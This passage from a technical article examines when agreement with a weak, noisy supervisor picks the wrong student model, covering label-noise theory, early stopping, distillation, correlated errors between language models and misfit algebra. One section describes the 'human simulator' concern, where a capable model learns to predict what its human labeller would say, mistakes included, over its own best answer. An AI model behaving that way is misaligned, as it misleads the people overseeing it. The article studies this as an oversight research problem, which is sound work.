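| 1 | Uniform, symmetric and class-preserving | The candidate with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest true error, for any data and any set of candidates |
| 2 | Any other kind | No such guarantee is possible, because some data and candidates will lead to the wrong choice |
| 3 | Class-preserving | If the best possible classifier is among the candidates, it has the lowest noisy error |
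| 4 | Symmetric and class-preserving, but more frequent for some inputs | The choice is right if the candidates' accuracy is uncorrelated with the noise rate |
| 5 | Uniform and class-preserving, but not symmetric | The choice can be wrong, but there is a limit on how much accuracy it loses |

The proof of Fact 2 starts with a single input whose correct answer is certainly "wolf", so "dog" and "fox" are equally wrong. A score that never misranks candidates must be the same for both wrong answers, so the noise must produce them equally often. The same argument applies to every class. Classes that tie before the noise must also tie after it, and only symmetric noise meets both requirements.

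The noise rate also has to be the same on every question. Suppose a supervisor makes random mistakes on 10% of easy yes/no questions and 40% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Student A gets every easy question and half of the hard ones right, so its accuracy is 75%. Student B gets 60% of the easy questions and all of the hard ones right, so its accuracy is 80%. But A's expected agreement with the supervisor is 70%, and B's is 59%. One more correct answer raises the expected number of matches by 0.8 on an easy question and by 0.2 on a hard one. This is a concern for weak-to-strong training, where much of the benefit of a stronger student may come from questions its supervisor finds hard.

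Fact 5 allows large losses in accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the noise changes 40% of the labels in each class to one specific other class, and the best noisy accuracy during training is 50%. The selected model could then be up to 33.3 points less accurate than the best available one.

### Noisy early stopping in experiments

Given these results, Toner and Storkey expected early stopping to do significantly worse on noisy labels than on clean ones under most kinds of noise. They tested this with neural networks on ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. They stopped training when validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs and kept the best checkpoint. Stopping on noisy labels did as well as stopping on clean labels in 93% of the 60 settings. For example, on handwritten digits with 80% symmetric noise and ordinary cross-entropy, stopping on noisy labels gave 88.4% accuracy,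 compared with 88.3% for clean labels and 34.2% for training to the end.

The 93% includes every setting where the two methods' ranges overlapped. Each range is the average of three runs plus or minus one standard deviation, so the test is generous when the runs vary a lot. In one setting, noisy stopping averaged 53.9% and clean stopping 75.1%, but the ranges overlapped because the noisy result had a standard deviation of 28 points. Most differences were much smaller, often below one point.

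Noisy stopping also beat full training in 75% of settings. The exceptions included all six losses on a version of CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise. Clean stopping also lost to full training in all six cases, so the main problem was that both rules stopped too soon, not that the labels were noisy.

Toner and Storkey found that noisy accuracy can be a poor guide for choosing the depth of a decision tree. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of checks on its features, and its depth is the maximum number of checks. They generated 2,000 examples in three classes and moved about 42% of the labels to the next class. This noise is class-preserving, because about 58% of the labels in each class remain correct. Yet the depth with the best noisy accuracy had a true accuracy 18 points below that of the best depth. When they trained a neural network on the same data, its noisy and true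 accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

Their partial explanation for the difference is that noisy accuracy depends on which wrong answers a model gives. Suppose the correct label appears 60% of the time, one wrong label 35% and another 5%. Two models are each right on 60% of examples, but when they are wrong, the first always gives the common wrong label and the second always gives the rare one. The first model's noisy accuracy is 50%, and the second's is 38%. A model of the first kind could therefore have higher noisy accuracy than a slightly more accurate model of the second kind.

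Accuracy on noisy labels can mislead early stopping only if one kind of error becomes more common during training while another becomes less common. In the networks Toner and Storkey tracked, the different kinds of error fell together and then rose together. On a three-digit version of the handwriting task, the two kinds reached their lowest points at epochs 5 and 6. They prove that if all kinds reach their minimum at the same epoch, noisy and true accuracy peak together, at least for the uniform noise they analyze. This applies to checkpoints from a single run. Models from different runs, or trees of different depths, don't have to follow the same pattern.

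*Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning in Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2025) gives a later theorem about the timing of the peak. It applies when each image has several correct labels but the training data records only one. According to the theorem, late in the early-learning phase, the expected noisy score peaks at the same time as the true score. The developer can therefore use the noisy score to choose an epoch, even though it may be too high or too low.

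Noisy stopping performed about as well as clean stopping only while the noise was class-preserving. Toner and Storkey compared the two methods at increasing noise rates on two datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing images, they used symmetric noise, which stops being class-preserving at 90%. On handwritten digits, they used asymmetric noise that gave some digits each of two wrong labels with probability η and kept the correct label with probability 1−2η, so each wrong label becomes more likely than the correct one when η exceeds one third. On both datasets, the two methods performed almost identically up to the threshold and diverged immediately after it.

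Noise can also cross this threshold on only some inputs. Nikolaou analyzes yes/no tasks where the correct answer is itself uncertain and labels flip more often in one direction. Suppose 30% of "no" labels become "yes" and 10% of "yes" labels become "no". An input with a 40% chance of being a "yes" then has a 54% chance of being labeled "yes". Students trained on such labels learn to answer "yes" whenever the true chance is above one third, instead of one half. Measuring agreement with held-out labels that have the same noise favors this mistake, and comparing the students with each other won't reveal it because they all make it. A developer who can estimate the two flip rates can correct the score. If the rates are equal, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged.

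### Why the guarantees don't cover a model as supervisor

A supervisor model that always outputs its most likely answer gives the same label every time it sees the same input. Wherever it is wrong, the wrong label therefore has a probability of 100% and the correct label has a probability of 0%. Class preservation fails at each of these inputs, even if the supervisor is right on 99% of inputs.

Average error rates can hide this. A supervising model might label 70% of wolves "wolf", 20% "dog" and 10% "fox", like the annotator in the earlier example, so its labels would satisfy diagonal dominance. But they would violate the class-conditional assumption, because the photograph determines which wolves the model calls dogs. A student that learned to recognize those photographs could answer "dog" for the same wolves. A perfect copy of the supervisor would agree with it on 100% of wolves, while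 a student that identified every wolf correctly would agree on only 70%.

Sampling labels from the supervisor's own probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If the supervisor gives a wrong answer an 80% probability, that answer will still be the most common label for that input. The correct label is the most common one only where the supervisor already gave it the highest probability.

One of the ten datasets from Toner and Storkey comes close to this situation. They trained a simple linear classifier, which recognized handwritten characters with only 28% accuracy, and replaced a random portion of the correct labels with its answers. This was the only dataset where noisy stopping had a lower average than clean stopping for all six losses. The difference was between 0.5 and 2.6 points for five losses and 21 points for the sixth, the highly variable case mentioned above. Most of these gaps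 are small compared with the variation between runs, so this is only weak evidence of a problem. The test was also milder than one with a real weak supervisor, which would have produced every label.

Agreement can still choose well without class preservation. The guarantees have to hold for any candidate, including a perfect copy of the supervisor, but a real student may be unable to become one. If the supervisor's mistakes come from chance details of its training, they may be fixed for each input but follow no pattern the student can learn. The student would then be about as likely to be right on new examples the supervisor gets wrong as on those the supervisor gets right, and the straight-line formula would be a good approximation. If the mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn, the formula no longer applies, and the student can score higher on agreement by repeating them.

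## Why does it matter whether the supervisor's mistakes can be predicted?

A student can learn to repeat a supervisor's mistakes on new examples only if those mistakes follow a pattern in the input, as when the supervisor tends to mark long answers correct. Predictable mistakes are therefore the main source of imitation bias.

They can also make accuracy fall while agreement keeps rising. Suppose a supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 held-out yes/no questions right. Of its 300 mistakes, 200 follow a pattern and 100 are random. A student might learn the task first and the pattern later:

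| Checkpoint | Right, out of the 700 | Right, out of the 200 | Right, out of the 100 | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 560 | 160 | 80 | 80% | 62% |
| Middle | 665 | 190 | 95 | 95% | 68% |
| Late | 665 | 20 | 95 | 78% | 85% |

Early stopping based on agreement would keep the late checkpoint, which is the least accurate of the three. If all 300 mistakes were random, the student would have no pattern to learn after the middle checkpoint, so its agreement wouldn't rise in this way.

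If a student learns the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes before it learns the task, it might never go through an accurate stage midway through training, and then no stopping rule could produce an accurate model.

### Experiments with different kinds of mistakes

Burns and colleagues ran three sets of experiments in which they controlled how easily a student could predict the supervisor's mistakes. None of the experiments tested model selection, so the claims below about what a developer would choose using held-out agreement are inferences from their designs.

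The first set used linear probes on SciQ, the dataset of science questions. The researchers ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations as a long list of numbers, or features, for each question. Each supervisor was a probe that could use only the first part of the list. The student could use those features and more, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples and had them label another 13,000 for the students.

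The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors. The students agreed with their supervisors on far more test examples than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied many errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students were trained on limited data with a mild penalty on large weights.

The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers took labels from a supervisor with 300 features and added different amounts of random noise. A student with all the features filtered out the random mistakes but kept the predictable ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the 300-feature supervisor had been before the noise was added.

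With the first kind of supervisor, held-out agreement would favor a perfect copy over a perfect student. With random flips, it would follow the straight-line formula for random errors. The mixture gives a similar line, but with a different quantity on it. If the noise leaves a share r of the original supervisor's labels unchanged, and a student matches those original labels at a rate g, then:

expected agreement with the noisy labels = (1−r) + (2r−1)·g

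As long as r is above 0.5, the score ranks students by how well they match the original supervisor. Suppose the supervisor was right 75% of the time and the noise left 80% of its labels unchanged (r = 0.8). A perfect copy of the supervisor would score 80%, and a perfect student would score 65%. Without the noise, they would score 100% and 75%, so the noise reduces the copy's lead from 25 points to 15 but doesn't remove it.

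In the second set of experiments, every set of labels for a dataset had the same error rate, but the errors fell on different examples. The last column of the table below is again inference.

| Examples with wrong labels | What would raise held-out agreement |
|---|---|
| Those a weaker model gets wrong | Learning the task, then learning the weaker model's habits |
| Random ones | Getting more answers right |
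| The longest prompts | Learning the task, then reversing the answer on long prompts |
| The shortest prompts | Learning the task, then reversing the answer on short prompts |
| Those the ceiling model is least confident about | Mostly getting the other examples right |
| Those the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence | Giving wrong answers to the clearest questions |

The ceiling model is the strong model fine-tuned on ground truth. Where it is least confident, it may be right only slightly more than half the time. A student with similar knowledge would then match the flipped labels slightly less than half the time, so flipping them would have little effect on its score. Where the ceiling model is confidently correct, a similar student would disagree with nearly every flipped label until it learned to reverse its answer.

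Burns and colleagues found that students' results varied widely with the structure of the errors, even though the labels were equally accurate. When the errors came from a weaker model, students often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. They began to learn them much sooner when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

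In the third experiment, every prompt included the weak supervisor's label, in words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" A student could match its supervisor perfectly by copying the label and ignoring the question. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. If the held-out prompts also included the label, choosing models by held-out agreement would favor this shortcut, because a student that always copied the label would score 100% without improving on its supervisor.

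### How closely do model mistakes resemble human ones?

Real supervisors' mistakes are more predictable than random flips but less predictable than a label written into the prompt. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) tested whether mistakes by models are a realistic substitute for mistakes by people. They trained a varied pool of image classifiers, used their answers as labels, and compared these with about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 photographs. The people were wrong only 4.8% of the time, so the researchers increased the share of mistakes among the human labels until the two error rates matched.

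The average difference between two sets of labels is measured on a scale from 0, for identical label distributions, to 1, for no overlap. At an error rate of 21.7%, the models' labels were 0.301 away from the human ones. Labels with random flips were 0.335 away, and labels with flips that depended only on the correct class were 0.320 away. The models' mistakes were the most human-like of the three, though not by much.

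Gu and colleagues also trained students on these labels and on randomly flipped labels with the same error rate. On two yes/no tasks, telling cats from dogs and classifying scans of lymph node tissue, most training methods produced less accurate students when the mistakes came from models than when they were random. Gu and colleagues suggest that models' mistakes tend to fall on ambiguous images near the boundary between the two classes, where labels are most informative. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 task, most methods did better with the models' mistakes. A model might confuse two mammals but is unlikely to label a mammal as a vehicle, so the student can learn something useful even from a wrong label.

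Predictable mistakes are therefore not always worse to train on. But they did more damage in these tests on yes/no tasks, which most weak-to-strong experiments on language use. They also affect selection separately, because a student that learns to confuse the same two mammals as its supervisor agrees with it more often on held-out images.

### Why do students often fail to copy?

Larger students tended to copy fewer errors in reward modeling as well as on language tasks. On language tasks, this pattern also held when the researchers used cross-entropy instead of the match rate. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with fairly limited fine-tuning data.

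On chess puzzles, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, but some of the extra disagreement may have come from different bad moves instead of corrections. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the performance gap.

Making the labels harder to copy did not help much either. When the researchers added random noise to the weak labels, students matched the labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

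A similar problem arises in knowledge distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger or better. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studied how closely students match their teachers. In one experiment, the student and teacher were image networks with the same architecture, and the researchers added artificial images labeled by the teacher to the student's training set. With few added images, the student was more accurate than the teacher. As they added more, the student's agreement with the teacher on test images rose, but its accuracy fell and it lost this advantage. A developer who used agreement to choose the amount of training data would therefore have chosen the largest set and the least accurate student.

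When the teacher was a combination of three networks, students that agreed with it more were also more accurate. This teacher was considerably more accurate than a single network, so copying its correct answers helped the student more than copying its mistakes hurt. Weak-to-strong training is closer to the first experiment, because a student that copies its supervisor perfectly cannot be more accurate than it.

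Even with the largest training set, the identical networks agreed on fewer than 80% of test images. Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to optimization, the process that adjusts a model's weights during training. One student matched its teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 epochs and on only 83% after 5,000. But a student that started with weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's reached nearly 100%, so weights that copied the teacher existed, but ordinary training didn't reach them.

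In a simpler case, the student copied the supervisor's mistakes easily. The supervisor was a small network trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits, with 84–86% accuracy. A student with the same design that saw enough of the supervisor's labels agreed with it on over 99% of test images, so it must have copied nearly all of the supervisor's mistakes. Errors that come from the chance details of a small training set can therefore still be predictable, at least for a student with the same design and plenty of data.

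More recent distillation studies also find that students copy their teachers imperfectly, but they differ on how agreement relates to performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students never match their teachers completely. In its tests, student and teacher had the same design, and students that agreed more with the teacher tended to gain more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and student performance.

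### When copying one mistake causes others

The data can also make a mistake hard to copy, if a student can't copy it without getting similar examples wrong. The 2024 theory by Lang and colleagues that included the "incredible" and "horrible" rule gives exact conditions for this. They define a neighborhood for each example, such as all the fluent paraphrases of a movie review. A student is robust on an example if it gives the same answer throughout the neighborhood.

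The other condition is expansion, which means that reviews the supervisor labels correctly have many neighbors among the reviews it gets wrong. This must hold for any sufficiently large group of correctly labeled reviews that the student also labels correctly and robustly. If the group makes up a share p of the correctly labeled reviews, its neighbors must make up more than c·p of the mislabeled ones, where c measures the strength of the expansion. Because the student is robust on the group, it must also be right about those neighbors.

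If the student is robust on every example and the theorem's other conditions hold, its error within one class satisfies:

student's error rate ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α·(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate in that class, which must be below one half. Without expansion, c is 0 and the bound is disagreement plus α. As c increases, the bound can fall below α, which guarantees that the student is more accurate than its supervisor. If the student isn't always robust, the bound has another term.

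Lang and colleagues checked the theory on IMDb movie reviews using their two-word rule as the supervisor. They estimated expansion by having language models paraphrase the reviews. The error rates below are the worst of five training runs.

| Correct label | Estimated c | Rule's error rate | Student's disagreement with the rule | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 4% |
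| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 35% |

The student corrected the rule on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones, as the theory had suggested it might. If each row's figures come from the same run, the student overrode about 86% of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews and about 41% on positive ones. It also got wrong about 23% of the positive reviews that the rule had labeled correctly. So a supervisor can make mistakes that are hard to copy in one class and easy to copy in another, and an overall agreement score would combine the two.

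The bound partly supports selection by agreement, because less disagreement with the supervisor gives a smaller upper bound on the student's error. But this only helps if expansion is strong and the student remains robust as its agreement rises. A student could gain agreement by treating two paraphrases differently, and the extra term for non-robust examples would then weaken the guarantee. A developer could test robustness without correct labels, but estimating expansion in this way requires them, because the developer needs to know which examples the supervisor got wrong.

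### The human simulator

Burns and colleagues warn that their results could be too optimistic about future models. Their student models had not been pretrained to imitate smaller models, so predicting a small model's mistakes may have been unusually hard for them. A model trained on a large amount of human writing will probably be much better at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes.

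Paul Christiano and colleagues had raised this concern in 2022, in theoretical work on how to get a highly capable model to report what it knows. Suppose a person trains the model by labeling its answers and sometimes labels them wrongly. The model could learn to give its own best answer, or it could learn to predict what the person would say, a failure they called the human simulator. Both approaches produce the same answer whenever the person is right, but only the simulator matches the training label when the person is wrong.

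Held-out labels from the same person would have the same problem, so agreement would favor the simulator. The experiment with the weak label in the prompt is an extreme version of this, because the student was given the supervisor's answer. A future model might be able to predict that answer from the question.

Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating the labels will generalize less well after ordinary fine-tuning. If they are right, the finding that larger students copy less is weak evidence about human supervisors. Larger models in the GPT-4 family were worse at imitating smaller ones, but that trend could reverse for a supervisor whose behavior the student knows well from pretraining.

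### How much do models' mistakes overlap?

A student can also share its supervisor's mistakes without having learned them from the weak labels. Two models pretrained on similar text may make the same mistakes from the start, and these raise held-out agreement too.

To help separate imitation from agreement that networks would show anyway, Stanton and colleagues trained one student on a teacher's outputs and another on the outputs of an independently trained teacher. They then measured how often each student agreed with the first teacher. The second student often agreed with that teacher nearly as much as the first student did, so much of the agreement came from what the networks had in common, including the many images they all got right.

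Goel and colleagues measured the overlap before weak-to-strong training began. Their score, CAPA, starts with the probability that two models give the same answer and adjusts for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as two independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. In their weak-to-strong experiments, students gained less from training when they started out more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this correlation arose because similar models also tended to have similar accuracy. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. The result doesn't show that similarity causes the smaller gains.

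The same study found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

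Random guessing is a weak baseline because almost every model tends to choose certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer. They then calculated how much more often the pair made the same mistake than these estimates predicted, on a scale where 0 is the predicted rate and 1 is the maximum. The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike, by a measure based on file compression, and 0.086 for the pairs whose writing differed most. Choosing a supervisor that differs from the student may therefore reduce shared mistakes, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than the baseline predicted.

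Similar overlap appears in specialized tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Using a committee as the supervisor would remove some individual errors but keep many of the shared ones, which a student is also most likely to make. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier work on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

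Kim and colleagues also tested something very close to held-out agreement by grading models against another model's answers. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the answers generally scored above their true accuracy, especially if they came from the same company as that model, while more accurate models scored below theirs. None of the graded models had trained on those answers, so shared errors alone were enough to bias the scores. A student trained on the supervisor's labels could have these shared errors and learn others from the labels.

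These measurements are consistent with the finding that larger students copied fewer errors. Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor small and made the student larger, so the two models became less alike. Goel and colleagues grouped models by accuracy, and the models in their most similar pairs were both highly capable. A much stronger student may share relatively few of a weak model's mistakes, while a student only slightly ahead of a capable supervisor may share many of them before it is trained on any weak labels.

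## Can the criterion rank models in exactly the wrong order?

The criterion can rank models in exactly the wrong order on tasks with numerical answers. In these tasks, developers keep the student with the lowest misfit, which is the average squared difference between its outputs and the supervisor's. Simple algebra shows exactly how mistakes shared by the student and supervisor affect this score. Under some conditions, the student with the lowest misfit is the least accurate of the candidates.

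### How shared errors lower misfit

A model's error on one example is its output minus the correct value. The difference between the student's output and the supervisor's is therefore the student's error minus the supervisor's error. Squaring this difference and averaging over all examples gives:

misfit = student error + supervisor error − 2 × overlap

Student error and supervisor error are now average squared errors. The overlap is the average product of the two models' errors on the same example (an inner product). It is positive when the models tend to be wrong in the same direction. The formula has the same form as the one for yes/no tasks, with the overlap in place of shared errors.

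The supervisor's error is the same for all of its students, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The overlap causes the imitation bias, because without it misfit would always rank the students correctly. For example, suppose a supervisor's answers are 2 units too high on half of the examples and correct on the rest, which gives it an error of 2. A perfect copy also has an error of 2, but its overlap is 2, so its misfit is 0. A perfect student has no error and no overlap, so its misfit is 2.

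### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student's misfit can show how much it has improved on its supervisor. In their setup, the student's pretrained representation of the data stays fixed, and training adjusts only a simple function on top of it, such as a final linear layer. They make three assumptions:

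- The functions the student can learn form a convex class, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the class. Linear functions satisfy this.
- The class contains the truth.
- Training finds the function in the class with the lowest possible misfit, measured over the whole data distribution.

Their Theorem 1 then states:

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

The student's gain over the supervisor is at least as large as its misfit. If the trained student moves a tiny step toward the truth, the new function is still in the class, because the class is convex. The student already has the lowest misfit in the class, so the step can't reduce misfit. The overlap must then be at least as large as the student's error, and putting that into the misfit formula gives the theorem.

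Charikar and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial regression tasks, with a 2-layer network as the supervisor and an 8-layer network as the student. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. This held even when they added a nonlinear function after the final layer, which makes the class non-convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### The reversal

If the student can learn any linear function of its features, the inequality becomes an equality. The student could then take a tiny step away from the truth as well as toward it, and neither step can reduce misfit. The overlap must therefore equal the student's error exactly, which gives:

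student error = supervisor error − misfit

Among students with the same supervisor, any decrease in misfit then comes with an equal increase in error, so the criterion ranks the students in exactly the reverse order of accuracy.

Suppose the task is to predict house prices from three features, floor area, garden size and age. The features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, so a model's error is the sum of the squared errors in its weights. Only floor area affects the price, and its correct weight is 2. The supervisor's weights for the three features are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, so its error is 0.25 + 2.25 + 1 = 3.5. With unlimited weak labels, each student learns the supervisor's weights for the features it can use.

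| Features the student can use | Misfit | Student error |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Area and garden | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Area, garden and age | 0 | 3.50 |

Misfit and error add up to 3.5 in every row. The classes are nested (each contains every function in the one before), so a larger class can always fit the supervisor at least as well as a smaller one, and the criterion favors the largest. But when all the classes contain the truth, the extra features can only help a student copy the supervisor's mistakes.

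### When the right order returns

The reversal depends on every class containing the truth. If a small class leaves out a feature that matters, its student makes an error that a student from a larger class might avoid. The next table uses the same supervisor and students but changes the correct weights. They are 2 for area, 2 for garden and 0 for age in the third column, and 2 for all three in the last column.

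| Features the student can use | Misfit | Error if area and garden matter | Error if all three matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 3.25 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Area and garden | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Area, garden and age | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The misfit column hasn't changed, because misfit doesn't depend on the truth. When garden size matters, the criterion correctly ranks the second student above the first but wrongly ranks the third above the second. When all three features matter, it ranks every student correctly. In general, adding a feature of this kind reduces the student's error when the correct weight is more than half the supervisor's weight. Copying even a rather inaccurate supervisor can therefore help on a feature the student would otherwise leave out.

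The criterion also ranks models correctly when the supervisor is nearly perfect. The supervisor's error and the overlap are then close to zero, so misfit is almost the same as the student's error. Charikar and colleagues saw this in their artificial tasks when they had the better model supervise the worse one. Misfit then measured how much accuracy the student lost compared with its supervisor.

Model size doesn't reliably show which case applies. In another test, where both networks were pretrained on much less data (5 tasks of 250 examples instead of 10 tasks of 2,000), the 8-layer network learned a worse representation than the 2-layer one, and misfit again measured a loss instead of a gain.

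### The part that depends on the truth

Li and Cai give an identity that separates what a developer can calculate from what they can't. They state it for students trained on mixtures of several supervisors' labels, but expanding the squares shows that it holds for any two students, A and B:

error of A − error of B = average of A² − average of B² − 2 × average of truth × (A − B)

Here A and B are the students' outputs. The first two averages require only unlabeled inputs. Only the last depends on the true labels, so it is the one number a developer lacks when comparing two students.

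Misfit fills this gap with the supervisor's answers:

misfit of A − misfit of B = average of A² − average of B² − 2 × average of supervisor × (A − B)

The criterion therefore goes wrong when the supervisor's errors line up with the differences between the students. In the house-price example, the first two students differ only in the weight they give to garden size. The first student's error minus the second's is −2.25 + 3 × the correct garden weight. With a correct weight of 0, the first student is better by 2.25, but substituting the supervisor's weight of 1.5 makes it look worse by 2.25.

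Li and Cai's two imaginary worlds show that even unlimited unlabeled data can't supply the missing number. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study a different model of weak-to-strong learning in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They prove that training on weak labels leaves an error that more data can't remove, although an idealized method that also uses data from the original strong model can remove it.

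### Early stopping with unlimited weak labels

The same problem can occur within a single training run. Gradient flow is an idealized version of ordinary training that takes infinitely small steps. For a student that is linear in its features and starts at zero, it has an exact formula. If the features are uncorrelated, the student learns each weight separately:

student's weight at time t = (1 − e^(−rate × t)) × supervisor's weight

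Suppose the student learns two features at rates of 1 and 0.1. The correct weights are 1 and 0, but the supervisor's are 1 and 0.5, so the supervisor is wrong only about the feature the student learns slowly.

| Time | Student error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.340 |
| 2.7 | 0.019 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| 30 | 0.226 | 0.001 |
| Limit | 0.250 | 0 |

Student error reaches its minimum of about 0.019 near time 2.7, when it is about 7% of the supervisor's error. It then rises to 0.25, where the student copies the supervisor perfectly. Misfit falls throughout, so a developer who waits for it to stop improving would train indefinitely. Held-out data doesn't help, because with unlimited weak labels, held-out misfit is the same quantity that training reduces.

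Swapping the two rates makes misfit rank every checkpoint correctly. The student then learns the supervisor's mistake first and the task later, and its error falls steadily from 1 to 0.25. The last checkpoint is the best, but it is only a copy of the supervisor.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of gradient flow to explain why a student can outperform its supervisor. Both models are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer, and the student has more neurons. In this setup, the student must stop training early to outperform its supervisor, because a student that trains to the end on unlimited weak labels copies its supervisor.

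*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives a formula for the student's error at every stopping time in the same kind of network. One part of the error falls as the student learns the task, while the other rises as the student picks up errors from the supervisor's own random features. If the target is simple and the supervisor is large enough to learn it, stopping at the right time brings the student's error down to roughly the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1. For example, if the supervisor's error were 0.01, the student's would be on the order of 0.0001.

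The formula is an approximation, but it closely matches their simulations. They also find that different parts of a more complicated target can need different stopping times. Stopping early enough to avoid the supervisor's errors may then leave part of the task unlearned.

### What changes with limited data

With a limited training set, held-out misfit still detects a student that has memorized random noise in the weak labels. Memorizing this noise adds errors that on average have no overlap with the supervisor's, so they raise the student's misfit and its true error by the same amount.

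In the first house-price example, suppose fitting noise adds 4 to the error of the student that uses all three features and almost nothing to the errors of the other two students. The three-feature student's misfit rises from 0 to 4, and the criterion now correctly ranks it last. But the criterion still ranks the student that uses area and garden size, with an error of 2.5, above the one that uses only area, with an error of 0.25.

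Limited data can also keep a student from copying its supervisor, even if training runs to the end. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study linear regression in which the student and supervisor can learn the same functions. They prove that the student does better than the supervisor only when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range, because it learns too little of the task with fewer labels and picks up the supervisor's noise with more. Enough labels would make the student an exact copy with zero misfit, so a developer who chose the amount of data by minimizing misfit would use too many.

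A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that such a penalty can let a student improve on a supervisor whose own penalty was too weak. But if the student can represent its supervisor exactly and has unlimited labels, removing the student's penalty always gives the lowest misfit. A developer who chose the penalty with the lowest misfit would therefore remove it and lose the improvement.

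In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study a yes/no task with limited data. Each artificial example contains an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both, plus noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can learn the easy pattern but guesses when an example contains only the hard one. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both patterns, because the supervisor correctly labels most examples that contain both. In their simulation, the supervisor was right 85.1% of the time.

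| Weak labels | What happened to the student |
|---|---|
| 75 | Fitted every training label, but was only about as accurate as the supervisor on new examples |
| 2,000 | Ended up more accurate than the supervisor without early stopping |
| 20,000 | Became nearly perfect early on, then lost accuracy as it fitted more of the weak labels |

For large training sets, Oh and colleagues prove that the student can be nearly perfect early in training. At that point it gives the correct answer on every training example, including those the supervisor labeled wrongly. In their simulations the student later got worse, but they did not prove that this must happen.

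The experiment measured agreement on the training labels, not on held-out ones, so it doesn't show which checkpoint the criterion would choose. If the student only forgot the hard pattern and started guessing, its held-out agreement would barely change, because on examples with only the hard pattern, a guessing student and a perfect student both match a guessing supervisor about half the time. If the student instead learned how the supervisor's guesses depend on the input, held-out agreement would rise and the criterion would favor the later checkpoint.

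Oh and colleagues also tried images of handwritten digits, with some digits made very faint. After a fixed 300 epochs, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This fits the theory, but the evidence is fairly weak because the results varied by several points between runs.

### Choosing among supervisors

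Charikar and colleagues suggest using their theorem to choose among students that learned from different supervisors. Their rule subtracts each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and selects the student with the smallest result. High misfit therefore counts in a student's favor, whereas the agreement criterion penalizes it.

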